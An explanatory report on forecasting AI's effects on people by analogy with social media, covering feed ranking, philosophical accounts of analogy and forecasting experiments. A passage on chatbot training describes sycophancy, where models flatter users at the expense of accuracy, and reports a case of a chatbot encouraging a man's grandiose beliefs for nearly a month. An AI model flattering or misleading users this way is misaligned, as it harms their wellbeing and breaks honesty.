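# Predicting AI's effects on people from social media and other past technologies

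## Why is AI compared with social media?

People forecasting how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect human thinking and behaviour have only a few years of experience with chatbots to draw on, so they often reason from an older technology, most often social media. The same comparison has produced opposite forecasts. Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, predicted in proto.life's *Social media, artificial intelligence and the battle for your brain* (2023) that AI would bring back social media's problems, magnified ten to a thousand times. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued in March 2026 that social media is populist and polarising and that AI may be the opposite, as quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

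In an analogy, the familiar case is called the source and the less familiar case is called the target. Here, social media is the source and AI is the target. Linguists use the same terms for metaphors. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* gives the common example of "attacking a position" in a debate, which describes argument (the target) in terms of war (the source). Raskin and Burn-Murdoch both think that social media divided people, and their forecasts for AI disagree only about its effect on public opinion. Raskin also expects AI to damage mental health, which Burn-Murdoch's argument doesn't cover.

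### How a feed and a chatbot work

A social feed is the stream of posts people see when they open Facebook, TikTok or X. Other users write most of the posts, and there are more than anyone will read. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. The company running the feed therefore uses a ranking algorithm, a program that orders the posts for each user. The company earns its money mainly from advertisers, who pay for users' attention.

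Nearly every large platform ranks posts by predicted engagement. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defines engagement as any score built only from a user's moment-to-moment actions, such as likes, clicks or minutes watched. Engagement gives a company feedback on every post it shows. The company may care more about next year's revenue, or about whether its users are content, but it has no good way to trace either back to the choice of one post for one person at one moment.

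Facebook's ranking score is a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1 and a comment counts 5. A holiday photo that a user will like with probability 0.30 and comment on with probability 0.01 scores 0.30 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.35. A political jibe with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.08 scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.08 × 5 = 0.50, so it ranks higher. If likes and comments counted equally, the photo would rank higher, with 0.31 to the jibe's 0.18. Real platforms have changed their feeds considerably by changing the measure. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time.

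Ranking also changes what people write. American politicians learned to post less civilly because incivility drew more attention. Narayanan warns against blaming either the algorithm or human nature alone for results that the two produce together. This matters when comparing feeds with AI, because part of what people call the effect of social media comes from other people competing for an audience.

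A chatbot writes a new reply to each question instead of ranking existing posts, and nobody but the user need ever see that reply. It runs on a large language model, which a company first trains to predict the next word (strictly, the next word fragment) in an enormous body of text. At that stage the model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. So the company pays people to compare answers and pick the better one, trains a second model to predict their choices, and adjusts the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. Companies now also do a lot of training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

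People often rate agreement highly, so a model trained on human ratings can become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In a mild case, a chatbot tells a user that a weak business plan is brilliant. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025) describes what looks like a severe case. He went through more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks, whom the chatbot had encouraged for nearly a month to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Social media feeds are similar in that the company also optimises for a human reaction that stands in for something harder to measure.

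Social media and AI also overlap more directly. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code that X published in January 2026 ranks posts with a transformer that X's engineers adapted from the language model Grok-1. Transformers are the type of neural network behind chatbots. Social apps now include chatbots, and feeds carry AI-generated material, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) point out in the Associated Press article *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*. A study of social media in 2026 may therefore be partly a study of AI, which was much less true of studies from ten years earlier.

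Raskin bases his forecast on this overlap. He calls social media "first contact with AI", a phrase his colleague Tristan Harris was already using in spring 2023 (Carrigan, 2023, *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*). In his account, the feed ran on a crude "curation AI" that picked posts to maximise engagement, and this alone was enough to cause polarisation, a mental health crisis and the loss of a shared reality. Generative AI, or "creation AI", is the second contact. Because nobody has fixed the problems from the first, he expects them to return in a larger form.

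"First contact" seems a fair description of feeds. In AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, Narayanan also calls recommendation algorithms probably the type of AI that most shapes people's experience online. But the fact that both technologies are called AI isn't enough to support Raskin's forecast. He assumes that ranking for engagement caused the ills on his list, and that software that writes text will affect people in the same ways as software that sorts posts. He gives no measurements to support his tenfold or thousandfold figures. His separate argument about companies' incentives doesn't depend on calling feeds AI.

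### Three uses of the comparison

Some people compare AI with social media to suggest questions, some to predict AI's effects and some to justify rules. The comparison can be strong enough for one of these purposes but much too weak for another.

Suggesting questions about AI is the use of the comparison that requires the least similarity to social media. Parents worried about hours of use, mental health, privacy and predators on social media, so it makes sense to check chatbots for the same problems. If the resemblance turns out to be shallow, little is lost beyond a study that finds nothing. A bigger danger is that this list of concerns is incomplete. In Pew Research Center figures that Huamani and Ortutay cite, 64% of American teenagers say they have used chatbots. The most common uses are looking things up and getting help with schoolwork, and only about 12% have turned to a chatbot for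 emotional support or advice. Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, told the reporters that he worries most about attachments to chatbots and about cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do a mental task instead of doing it oneself. A list of concerns based on Instagram alone would probably omit cognitive offloading.

Someone who predicts effects makes a much stronger claim, that AI will change people in a particular direction. Raskin and Burn-Murdoch both do this, as does Eric Levitz, who wrote in Vox in March 2026 that AI "may partially reverse" social media's effects on public opinion. The philosopher Dan Williams, quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), calls language models "technocratising" because he thinks they shift influence back to experts. Such claims can turn out to be false, and researchers can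 test at least parts of them. This report focuses on prediction from here on, partly because arguments for new rules so often depend on it.

Some arguments for rules, though, compare AI companies with social media companies instead of predicting effects on users. Luca Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, draws on his time at Twitter, where he co-founded a machine learning ethics team in 2017. Platforms in those years let outside researchers see internal data, but later cut off that access. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Belli sees AI companies in a similar position today, running their own safety tests by methods they choose, and he wants legally binding outside checks. His comparison of the companies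 would hold even if chatbots affected users quite differently from social media feeds.

A rule can also be reasonable on weaker evidence than a forecast needs. A one-in-five chance of serious harm to children may justify a precaution with few downsides, even though it is too low to predict that the harm will happen. Much of the politics follows this reasoning. Smith (2026) writes in *Politicians couldn’t keep kids off social media. They’ll try again with AI* that American leaders of both parties are confronting AI before it becomes as omnipresent as vertical video. Companies have also acted sooner with AI. OpenAI introduced teen accounts about four years after launching ChatGPT, while Meta introduced them on Instagram in 2024, 12 years after buying it.

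Specific rules for social media are harder to apply to AI than the general advice to act early. In the summer of 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with US states that included new protections for young users, and experts told Huamani and Ortutay that those protections would be hard to apply to AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University gave the example of time limits. A two-hour cap or a night-time curfew is easier to defend for a feed than for a program that a teenager also uses as a tutor. Belli finds a similar problem with audits, because outsiders can collect what a feed shows to public profiles, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. The law professor Nita Farahany said in the proto.life interview with Raskin that she would rather have lawmakers address the concerns shared by feeds, generative AI and brain-reading devices than write separate rules for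 each.

### Other things people compare AI with

Social media is one of many things AI is compared to. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI and notes what each one brings to policymakers' attention. It sorts them into five groups, and one example from each shows the range.

| What the analogy is about | Example | What it brings to attention |
|---|---|---|
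| What AI is | Black box | Opacity, loss of human control, poor accountability |
| How AI works | Pattern-matcher, or "stochastic parrot" | Bias, mimicry of intelligence, fundamental limits |
| How people relate to AI | Tool | Reliability and engineering |
| What people use AI for | Companion | Privacy, excessive trust, deception, dignity |
| AI's side effects | Societal pollutant | Damage to the quality of information online |

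Social media is not among the 55. The closest entry is probably "misinformation amplifier", which covers only a small part of what people mean by the comparison. Other comparisons go beyond gadgets and media. For example, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) likens language models to markets and bureaucracies.

An analogy emphasizes some aspects of a technology and obscures others. Calling AI a black box emphasizes how little anyone can see inside the system, and plays down the people who designed it and their value judgments. The choice of analogy can also affect court rulings worth a great deal of money. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post, and social media companies depend on it. If judges liken a chatbot to a search engine, Maas explains, its maker might get some of that protection.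 If they decide that the chatbot produces its own content, the maker could be legally responsible for what it writes, including claims it makes up.

Maas also holds that an analogy cannot in some sense be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This view is sensible when analogies are used to frame a policy problem, but it suits prediction poorly because a prediction based on an analogy can turn out to be false.

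### Some terms for evidence about cause and effect

The best way to find out whether an analogy changes people's minds is usually a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, so that the groups differ on average in nothing else. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky ran one in 2011, in which some participants read a description of crime as a beast and others as a virus. The "beast" readers leaned further toward law-and-order policies, and because they were assigned at random, the wording is the likely reason. Maas notes that a majority of the "virus" readers also favoured law and order, though a smaller one. Researchers can also test the effects of social media feeds by experiment. Scientific American describes a team that used a browser tool to alter people's real feeds, without needing the platform's approval, and changed how much sadness and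 anger those people reported while scrolling.

Without random assignment, it is harder to tell what causes what. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and found 20 dominant metaphors in the answers. The metaphors, together with the warmth, competence and human likeness they implied, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. This doesn't show that the word "thief" lowers trust, because an illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators may both distrust AI and call it a thief for that reason. This problem is called confounding, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, and so creates or distorts a link between them. Similarly, a teenager whose parents are separating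 may scroll through social media more and feel worse, even if the scrolling does no harm.

Then there is the size of an effect. Studies measure mood or loneliness on different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

effect size = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

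Suppose that loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that people randomly assigned to give up an app for a month end up 2 points less lonely than those who kept it, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, this would move a person from the middle of the range to about the 46th percentile, a change few people would notice in themselves. The effect is easier to see across a whole population, where the share of people more than two standard deviations lonelier than the old average would fall from about 2.3% to 1.8%, a drop of roughly one fifth.

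## What makes an argument from one technology to another strong or weak?

Raskin and others who expect AI to repeat the harms of social media are making an argument from analogy. Philosophers have studied such arguments since Aristotle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out their basic form. With S for the source and T for the target, it runs roughly as follows:

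1. S resembles T in some known respects.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. So T plausibly has Q as well, or something like it.

If S is social media and T is AI, Q could be any effect that people attribute to social media, such as making politics more divided. The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, so the premises give it at most some support, and how much varies widely. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes, which works because similar equations govern both. The philosopher Thomas Reid made a much weaker argument in 1785, that other planets might have inhabitants because they orbit the sun and spin on an axis as Earth does, and several have moons. He claimed only that the idea was "not unreasonable".

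Here, "plausibly" can mean either that Q has a certain probability of being true of T or only that Q deserves a proper investigation. People who use social media to predict AI's effects need the first meaning, but the second is enough for those who use it only to suggest questions.

### Why counting similarities doesn't work

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between two cases the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. Social media feeds and chatbots are similar in that companies adjust both in response to what users like. They differ in that other people write most of what appears in a feed, while a model writes a chatbot's replies. The neutral analogy covers features of the older technology that the newer one may or may not share. For instance, people kept using feeds for well over a decade, but it is too early to know whether they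 will do the same with chatbots. The neutral feature that an argument tries to show the newer technology shares is called the hypothetical analogy.

The strength of an argument from one technology to another depends on whether their similarities and differences are relevant to the conclusion, not just on how many there are. Logic textbooks advise that an analogy gets stronger with every similarity and weaker with every difference. John Stuart Mill thought that any resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless it is known to be irrelevant. An example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows why that exception is important. "Has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" among line segments: everything matches itself, if A matches B then B matches A, and if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C. Swans of the same colour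 tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this resemblance that lines of the same length do too.

According to the textbooks, an analogy is also weaker the less we know about the two cases, and more plausible the less its conclusion claims. These two guidelines conflict when applied to Reid's argument about the planets. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because he concluded so little, while Mill seems to have rejected it because so much about the planets was unknown. The guidelines will often conflict for forecasts about AI too.

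### Hesse's table

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse arranged analogies in a two-column table, where each row pairs a feature of the source with its counterpart in the target. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the two cases, such as Earth and Mars both orbiting the sun. Vertical relations connect the features of a single case, such as sunlight helping to sustain life on Earth. Reid's list included sunlight, which has an obvious vertical relation to life, but also spinning on an axis, which is harder to connect with life.

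Hesse set three conditions for a sound analogy. First, the two cases must share some observable similarities, beyond a shared equation. Second, the relations between properties within the source must be causal, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. Third, the target must not be known to lack a property or causal relation that is essential in the source. Scientists once modelled heat as a fluid, but that analogy eventually failed the third condition. A fluid keeps its total quantity as it flows, which was central to the analogy, and scientists discovered that heat isn't conserved because it can turn into work.

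All three conditions look too strict. The first would exclude the fruitful analogy between gravity and electrical attraction, which depends on the two obeying laws of the same mathematical form. The second would exclude Benjamin Franklin's 1749 argument that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. He listed twelve properties that lightning and the electrical fluid shared, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and the sulphurous smell. He knew of no causal link between these properties and the attraction to points, but so many shared properties made it reasonable to expect one more, and he proposed an experiment to test this.

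The third condition is hard to apply because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. For example, chatbots, unlike social media, lack an audience of other users. This difference could be decisive in an argument about political hostility but irrelevant to one about teenagers staying up too late.

### Bartha's two requirements

Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford entry, tried to keep what was right in Hesse's conditions and loosen the rest. He first requires a prior association, meaning a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and Q. The connection can be causal, but it can also be a mathematical proof or a strong correlation, so Franklin's argument is no longer ruled out. He also requires potential for generalisation, meaning there is no compelling reason to think the connection couldn't extend to the target.

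In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) turns these requirements into a test. Someone applying it lists the critical factors, which are the features of the source that the connection depends on, and then checks the target for their counterparts. The argument passes if at least one counterpart is known to be present and none is known to be absent. Bartha claims only that the conclusion of an argument that passes is worth investigating.

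He illustrates the test with a problem in geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, which has the largest area? If the sides are x and y, a fixed perimeter means that x + y equals some constant c, so the area is

x × y = x(c − x)

The slope of this expression is c − 2x, which is zero when x = c/2. Both sides are then equal, so the answer is a square. By analogy, a cube should have the largest volume of all boxes whose edges have the same total length. The proof used the formulas for perimeter and area, the fixed perimeter and the calculus test for a maximum, so these are the critical factors. All of them have counterparts for boxes, so the conjecture is a good one before anyone proves it. A rectangle has four corners and a box has eight, but this difference doesn't matter because the proof never used the number of corners.

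### From feeds to chatbots: polarisation

The same procedure works for a forecast about AI, such as the argument that chatbots will increase polarisation because social feeds did. Polarisation here means that political groups move further apart in their opinions or come to dislike each other more. Whether social feeds increased it is disputed, but this example assumes they did.

| Feature | Social feeds (source) | Chatbots (target) | Type of analogy | Possible link to polarisation |
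|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | Free versions exist | Positive | None known |
| Users | Popular with the young | Popular with the young | Positive | None known |
| Owners | Large firms | Large firms | Positive | None on its own |
| What companies optimise for | Predicted engagement | Partly, people's ratings of answers | Positive | May favour content that agrees with the user |
| Who writes the content | Mostly other users | The model | Negative | Users may attack their opponents |
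| Audience | Other people see and react to posts | Usually only the user sees the reply | Negative | Writers may turn hostile to get attention |
| Length of use | Over ten years for many people | Not yet known | Neutral | Small effects could build up |
| Outcome | More polarisation (assumed) | More polarisation? | Hypothetical | The claim in question |

The first three rows make the two technologies look alike but add almost nothing to the argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have studied 20 earlier media, 10 free and 10 paid, and that three in each group increased polarisation. The rate is 30% for free media and 30% for all media, so learning that chatbots are free would not change the forecast. Adding a dozen more rows of this kind, such as both products needing electricity and both displaying text, would not make the conclusion any more likely.

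Price could matter indirectly. A free feed depends on advertising, which gives the company a reason to rank posts by engagement, and this may favour provocative ones. But then the ranking matters more than the price. A company could offer a free chatbot to attract paying subscribers without ranking provocative posts, so we can't infer that it ranks them just because the chatbot is also free.

Judging the other rows requires an account of how feeds increased polarisation. One possible account starts with American politicians, who learned to post less civilly as they competed for an audience. Readers who see more hostile posts as a result may come to think worse of the other side. The critical factors in this account are an audience, many writers competing for it, and a ranking that rewards hostility. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot has neither the audience nor the competing writers.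 By Bartha's test this is a critical disanalogy, so the argument fails however many similarities remain in the table.

This failure means the argument gives no reason to think chatbots will polarise people, but it doesn't show that they won't. Anyone who thinks chatbots will bring people together, as Burn-Murdoch suggests they may, needs separate evidence.

Another possible account is that a feed learns a user's opinions from their likes and shows more posts that support those opinions, and the user's views harden after years of meeting little disagreement. The critical factors are then a system adjusted to users' approval, a tendency for people to approve of agreement, and a hardening effect of repeated agreement. The first two have counterparts in chatbots, as the problem of sycophancy shows. If nothing rules out the third, the argument is strong enough to justify testing whether flattering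 conversations about politics make people more extreme.

So the same table can support two different conclusions, depending on how social media affected people. If feeds divided people only by rewarding hostility, the account based on agreement has no prior association to carry over to AI, and chatbots' flattery of their users wouldn't support the analogy. A forecaster who knows that feeds increased polarisation, but not how, can't tell which rows of the table matter. Evidence about how social media works is therefore at least as important to the forecast as knowledge of AI.

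### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks that no general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he first describes cases where people were misled by what he calls bare analogy, which infers that two things that share one property will share another. The depressions Galileo saw on the moon resembled seas on Earth but held no water. Sound and water waves need a medium to travel through, so physicists assumed that light waves needed one too, and called it the ether. Requiring the source of the analogy to contain a real causal link would not have prevented this mistake, because air really does carry sound.

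Philosophers have responded by adding conditions, and Norton expects them to keep adding more forever. He argues that anyone using such a scheme, however elaborate, has to rely on intuition at some point. The polarisation example partly supports him, since Bartha's test gave a clear answer only after someone had chosen an account of how feeds work.

Norton instead looks for a particular fact that covers both cases, which he calls the fact of analogy. Galileo saw through his telescope that bright points appeared on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, and then grew until they joined it. Mountain tops on Earth catch the light in the same way at sunrise. Galileo inferred that the moon has mountains and calculated that the highest rise about four miles. In Norton's reconstruction, the inference was good because straight rays of sunlight cast shadows on the moon just as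 they do on Earth. It depended little on the resemblance between the two bodies, so Galileo could equally have described a person turning towards a lantern, whose nose catches the light before the rest of the face.

A case from nuclear physics shows how Norton would have people handle a doubtful analogy. In the 1930s physicists modelled the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf later listed similarities between the two, such as a volume roughly proportional to the number of particles. They also listed serious differences, such as that quantum mechanics governs the particles in a nucleus while the molecules of a drop follow classical physics. They then worked out what the model predicted and compared the predictions with measurements, rather than trying to weigh the similarities against the differences.

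The model did badly on the energy levels of nuclei but well on fission, the splitting of a nucleus. It implies that a nucleus will split at the slightest disturbance once Z²/A reaches about 42, where Z is the number of protons and A is the total number of protons and neutrons. For the most common form of uranium, Z²/A is 92²/238, or about 36, which is close enough to the limit to explain why uranium is prone to fission. Because an analogy can be good for one prediction and poor for another, an overall verdict on whether AI is like social media would be of little use.

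The forecast that chatbots will polarise people might rest on the general claim that people become more extreme when they keep hearing that their political opinions are right. If this is true, and chatbots do keep telling people so, then the forecast follows whether or not chatbots resemble social media feeds in any other way. Evidence for the general claim could come from social media, partisan newspapers and conversations among like-minded friends.

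### Bartha's reply and Norton's answer

Bartha, replying to a draft that Norton posted in 2018, agrees that there is no universal formula. His main complaint is that Norton's approach works only when someone can already identify a fact that covers both cases and has independent evidence for it. Often the research is trying to find that fact. For example, some nineteenth-century physicists noticed that hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies and suspected that atoms vibrate like tuning forks. They had no independent evidence of anything that atoms and tuning forks had in common. They looked for simple whole-number ratios between the frequencies, and Bartha thinks the idea was sensible to pursue even though it eventually failed. He makes a similar point about archaeologists who interpret ancient rock art by looking at how the San people of southern Africa use similar images. The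 archaeologists have no general law about such images, and a useful one may emerge only after many comparisons.

In *Author's responses*, Norton (2020) accepts nearly all of this as a description of how scientists work. But he argues that an inference is justified only by a true fact that covers both cases, whether or not the scientist can state it. The hydrogen frequencies turned out to come from quantum jumps, which have nothing to do with the vibrations of a tuning fork, so Norton calls the physicists' inference a fallacy, however promising it looked at the time.

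Bartha and Norton judge arguments at different stages. Bartha asks which ideas deserve attention before the facts are in, while Norton asks which conclusions the facts support. Anyone forecasting the long-term effects of chatbots today is in much the same position as the tuning-fork physicists, so Bartha's test is the more practical one to start with. But passing it shows only that a forecast is worth investigating. Norton seems right that greater confidence has to come from finding out whether the proposed cause operates in chatbots, and listing more similarities can't replace that.

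### Why people think of social media first

In *Analogy* (2025), the psychologist Dedre Gentner divides reasoning by analogy into three steps, which are recalling a source case, mapping it onto the target case and evaluating the result. Her structure-mapping theory, first published in 1983, is mainly about the second step. According to the theory, people match the relations in one case with the relations in another, and pair things that play the same role even if they look nothing alike. If we compared a social media feed with a chatbot, posts would pair with replies, and likes with the ratings people give those replies. The shared relation is that a company adjusts a system to win more approval, and the system then produces more of whatever people approve of. Matching two cases this way also reveals alignable differences, which are differences between the paired parts, such as who writes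 the content. People can use these differences to make predictions too.

Gentner holds that people prefer analogies that match whole systems of connected relations, especially causal ones, over those that match isolated similarities. Judging analogies by this principle, called systematicity, is better than counting shared features, but a closer match isn't always a stronger argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so Mars today is the closer match for Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so the warmer, less similar Mars was more likely to have life. The same can happen with media. If feeds polarised people despite showing them some news from the other side, then a chatbot that also showed such news would resemble feeds more closely than one that didn't, but would be less likely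 to polarise people.

People are much worse at the first step, recalling a useful source. *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval* (Trench and Minervino, 2014) tested this with popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants read about a situation with the same underlying structure as events in one of the films, and had to come up with a persuasive analogy for it. For some participants, the situation also shared surface details with the film. Gentner reports that 70% of them used the film, against 30% of the others. The film was equally relevant for both groups, so many people in the second group failed to think of a film they knew and could have used. A second experiment, with memories from participants' own lives, also found a strong effect of surface similarity.

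That design compares good sources that are easy to spot with good sources that are hard to spot, while a later study compared good sources with bad ones. Minervino and Trench (2022), in *Structural vs. Superficial Similarity During Unprompted Analogical Retrieval*, had people in Argentina read about geologists who recreate the earthquakes of one of Saturn's moons in the Arizona desert and plan to show them to visiting scientists. An official doubts that the project is safe, the barrier fails during his inspection, and he shuts the project down. The story has the same plot as *Jurassic Park*, with earthquakes in place of dinosaurs. The earthquakes and a rescue firefighter flying a helicopter also appear in the disaster film *San Andreas*, but its plot is completely different. Of the 50 participants who remembered both films well, 52% said that *San Andreas* had come to mind and only 14% said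 *Jurassic Park*.

The result was similar for events in the news. Participants read about an animal protection group in Ottawa that bans beaver hunting and is then caught hunting beavers. The matching scandal was a birthday party for the Argentine president's partner, held at the presidential residence while his own pandemic rules banned such gatherings. Only 5.8% thought of the party, while 38.5% thought of the capybaras, large rodents that had overrun a wealthy gated community near Buenos Aires.

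Not every experiment agrees. As Minervino and Trench report, Raynal and colleagues found in 2020 that people recalled structural matches about 80% of the time, nearly four times as often as surface matches. Minervino and Trench think this is because participants had read only six to eight stories beforehand and could have checked them one by one. Their explanation is reasonable, and if it is right, their own results are a better guide to how columnists and politicians find comparisons, since they have a lifetime of memories to search.

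None of these experiments covered AI, so they can't show why people so readily compare it to social media. The two are similar on the surface, since both appear on a phone, often in the hands of the same teenagers. Social media is also the most recent technology to have caused comparable public alarm. The experiments didn't test the effect of recency, but it probably plays some part. The two are also causally similar, because companies adjust both to win users' approval. Surface similarity can itself be some evidence of deeper similarity, because, as Gentner points out, things that look alike in ordinary life often work alike. Two apps that look alike may well share a business model.

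Forecasters who choose past technologies for causal reasons will probably choose different ones for different outcomes. They might use social media to forecast AI's effect on teenagers' attention, but calculators or satellite navigation to forecast lost skills. Someone who uses social media for every effect of AI is more likely to have chosen it because it is familiar. The comparison could still be correct, but this is a reason to look for others before settling on it.

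Experts are better than beginners at recalling cases that share only an underlying structure with the one at hand, perhaps because they have learned general terms for the patterns in their field. Other people can get some of this benefit by describing a new technology without its surface details. For example, they could describe a chatbot as an adviser who sees one client at a time and keeps the job by pleasing them. That description brings to mind courtiers, private tutors and salespeople, whom a search for things that look like an app would miss.

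## How well have earlier technologies predicted the effects of later ones?

A forecaster can choose an analogy for good causal reasons and still predict badly. The obvious way to test forecasting by analogy is to have some people use it and others not, then compare how many of their forecasts come true. This would be very hard for the social effects of new technologies because they take years to appear. The closest tests come from research on forecasting in other fields.

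### Experiments on forecasting by analogy

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspected that people who forecast by analogy find one case that supports what they already expect and then stop looking. They designed a procedure called structured analogies to prevent this. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, notes how each resembles and differs from the current situation, and scores its similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also picks, from a prepared list of outcomes, the one closest to what happened in each past case. An administrator then makes the forecast by a fixed rule, which for Green and Armstrong was to take the outcome of the case the expert had scored as most similar.

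They tried this on eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary so that the experts wouldn't recognise them. The experts read a description of no more than two pages, with three to six possible outcomes. Some simply picked the outcome they expected, and others filled in the analogies questionnaire. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| What the experts had to predict | Random guessing | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies |
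|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a hostile bid for a telecoms company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| End of an artists' sit-in at a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Whether professional players would strike, and for how long | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Result of mediation over a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Number of new plants a manufacturer would order | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Whether a supermarket chain would accept a new sales plan | 33 | 38 | 50 |
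| End of a border dispute over water | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| End of a nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Unaided experts did barely better than chance, and structured analogies raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points. On Green and Armstrong's one-sided test, a gain this large would have about a 4% probability if the method made no difference. But most of the gain came from the players' strike and the water dispute. Across the other six conflicts, the average gain was less than 5 points, and each percentage in the table is based on only 8 to 20 forecasts.

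Green and Armstrong also didn't assign experts to the two methods at random, so the experts who used analogies might have been better forecasters anyway. But 44 of the unaided forecasts came from experts who received the analogies questionnaire and couldn't think of a similar case, and these were slightly more accurate than the forecasts of experts who weren't asked for analogies. If knowing similar cases were just a mark of a good forecaster, the 44 should have been less accurate.

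Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Confidence was a much worse guide to accuracy than experience. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, experts who forecast conflicts without any method were right 28% of the time when they felt sure and 41% when they felt unsure.

A later test involved technology more directly. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government schemes in a European country. One offered students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other taught parents about internet safety. The experts had to predict, for example, what percentage of eligible students would buy a laptop. Those who used a simplified version of structured analogies were only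 8.4% more accurate on average than those who used unaided judgment. Experts who revised their forecasts after seeing a summary of the group's answers improved by 27%, and a group that discussed the questions over dinner improved by 54.4%. That last figure comes from one group of five people, who had also recalled analogies beforehand, so it isn't strong evidence that discussion is better than analogy.

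Acting out a situation may predict its outcome better than comparing it with other situations. In another study, Green and Armstrong asked people to predict the decisions made in nine conflicts by thinking hard about the roles of the parties. Experts were right 31% of the time and students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of students played the roles and negotiated with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably an experiment in which people use a chatbot for several weeks while researchers measure the effects on them.

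Careful use of analogy seems to help somewhat on problems like strikes and takeovers, where there are many past cases and an expert can choose between a few possible outcomes. Someone forecasting what chatbots will do to friendship has far fewer past cases and no agreed list of outcomes.

### Reference-class forecasting

A forecaster can use a whole set of past cases, called a reference class, instead of relying on the most similar one. The forecaster bases a starting estimate on how those cases turned out, then adjusts it for anything special about the new case.

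Green and Armstrong retell an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a small team on a course in decision-making for Israeli high schools. He asked everyone how long their proposal to the education ministry would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced member of the team to recall similar projects. The man said that about 40% of those teams had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought Kahneman's team was probably below average, and the project ended up taking eight years. The man already knew about the other projects but hadn't used that knowledge until Kahneman asked.

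A 1994 experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross supports the same conclusion. They asked 123 people to predict when they would finish a computer assignment, and most predictions were too optimistic. People who first recalled similar tasks were twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted.

Planners estimate the cost of roads and railways from the results of similar projects. The method suits this task because there are many such projects, someone has usually recorded how they went, and people agree on what counts as late or over budget. It is less suited to predicting how new media will affect people. There have been perhaps a dozen mass media since the novel, and although there is a long record of alarm about them, researchers measured few of their effects well. People also use "harm" to mean anything from violence to lost sleep.

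### Alarms over novels, radio, comics and television

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes how similar past alarms about new technologies have been. Critics of novels in the 18th century warned of reading addiction, which they associated with risk-taking and immoral behaviour. Radio later prompted similar fears as the number of sets in the United States grew from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared their habit to that of an alcoholic. The children who consumed the most were also more nervous and had more trouble with eating and sleep. Preston took this as a sign of harm, but children who were already anxious may have been more drawn to the dramas.

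In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His book helped bring about laws restricting comics, but teenage aggression continued. People then blamed television. An American task force concluded that violent programmes were a major contributor to violence in society, although earlier studies had found that television didn't make children more aggressive. People later blamed video games and social media.

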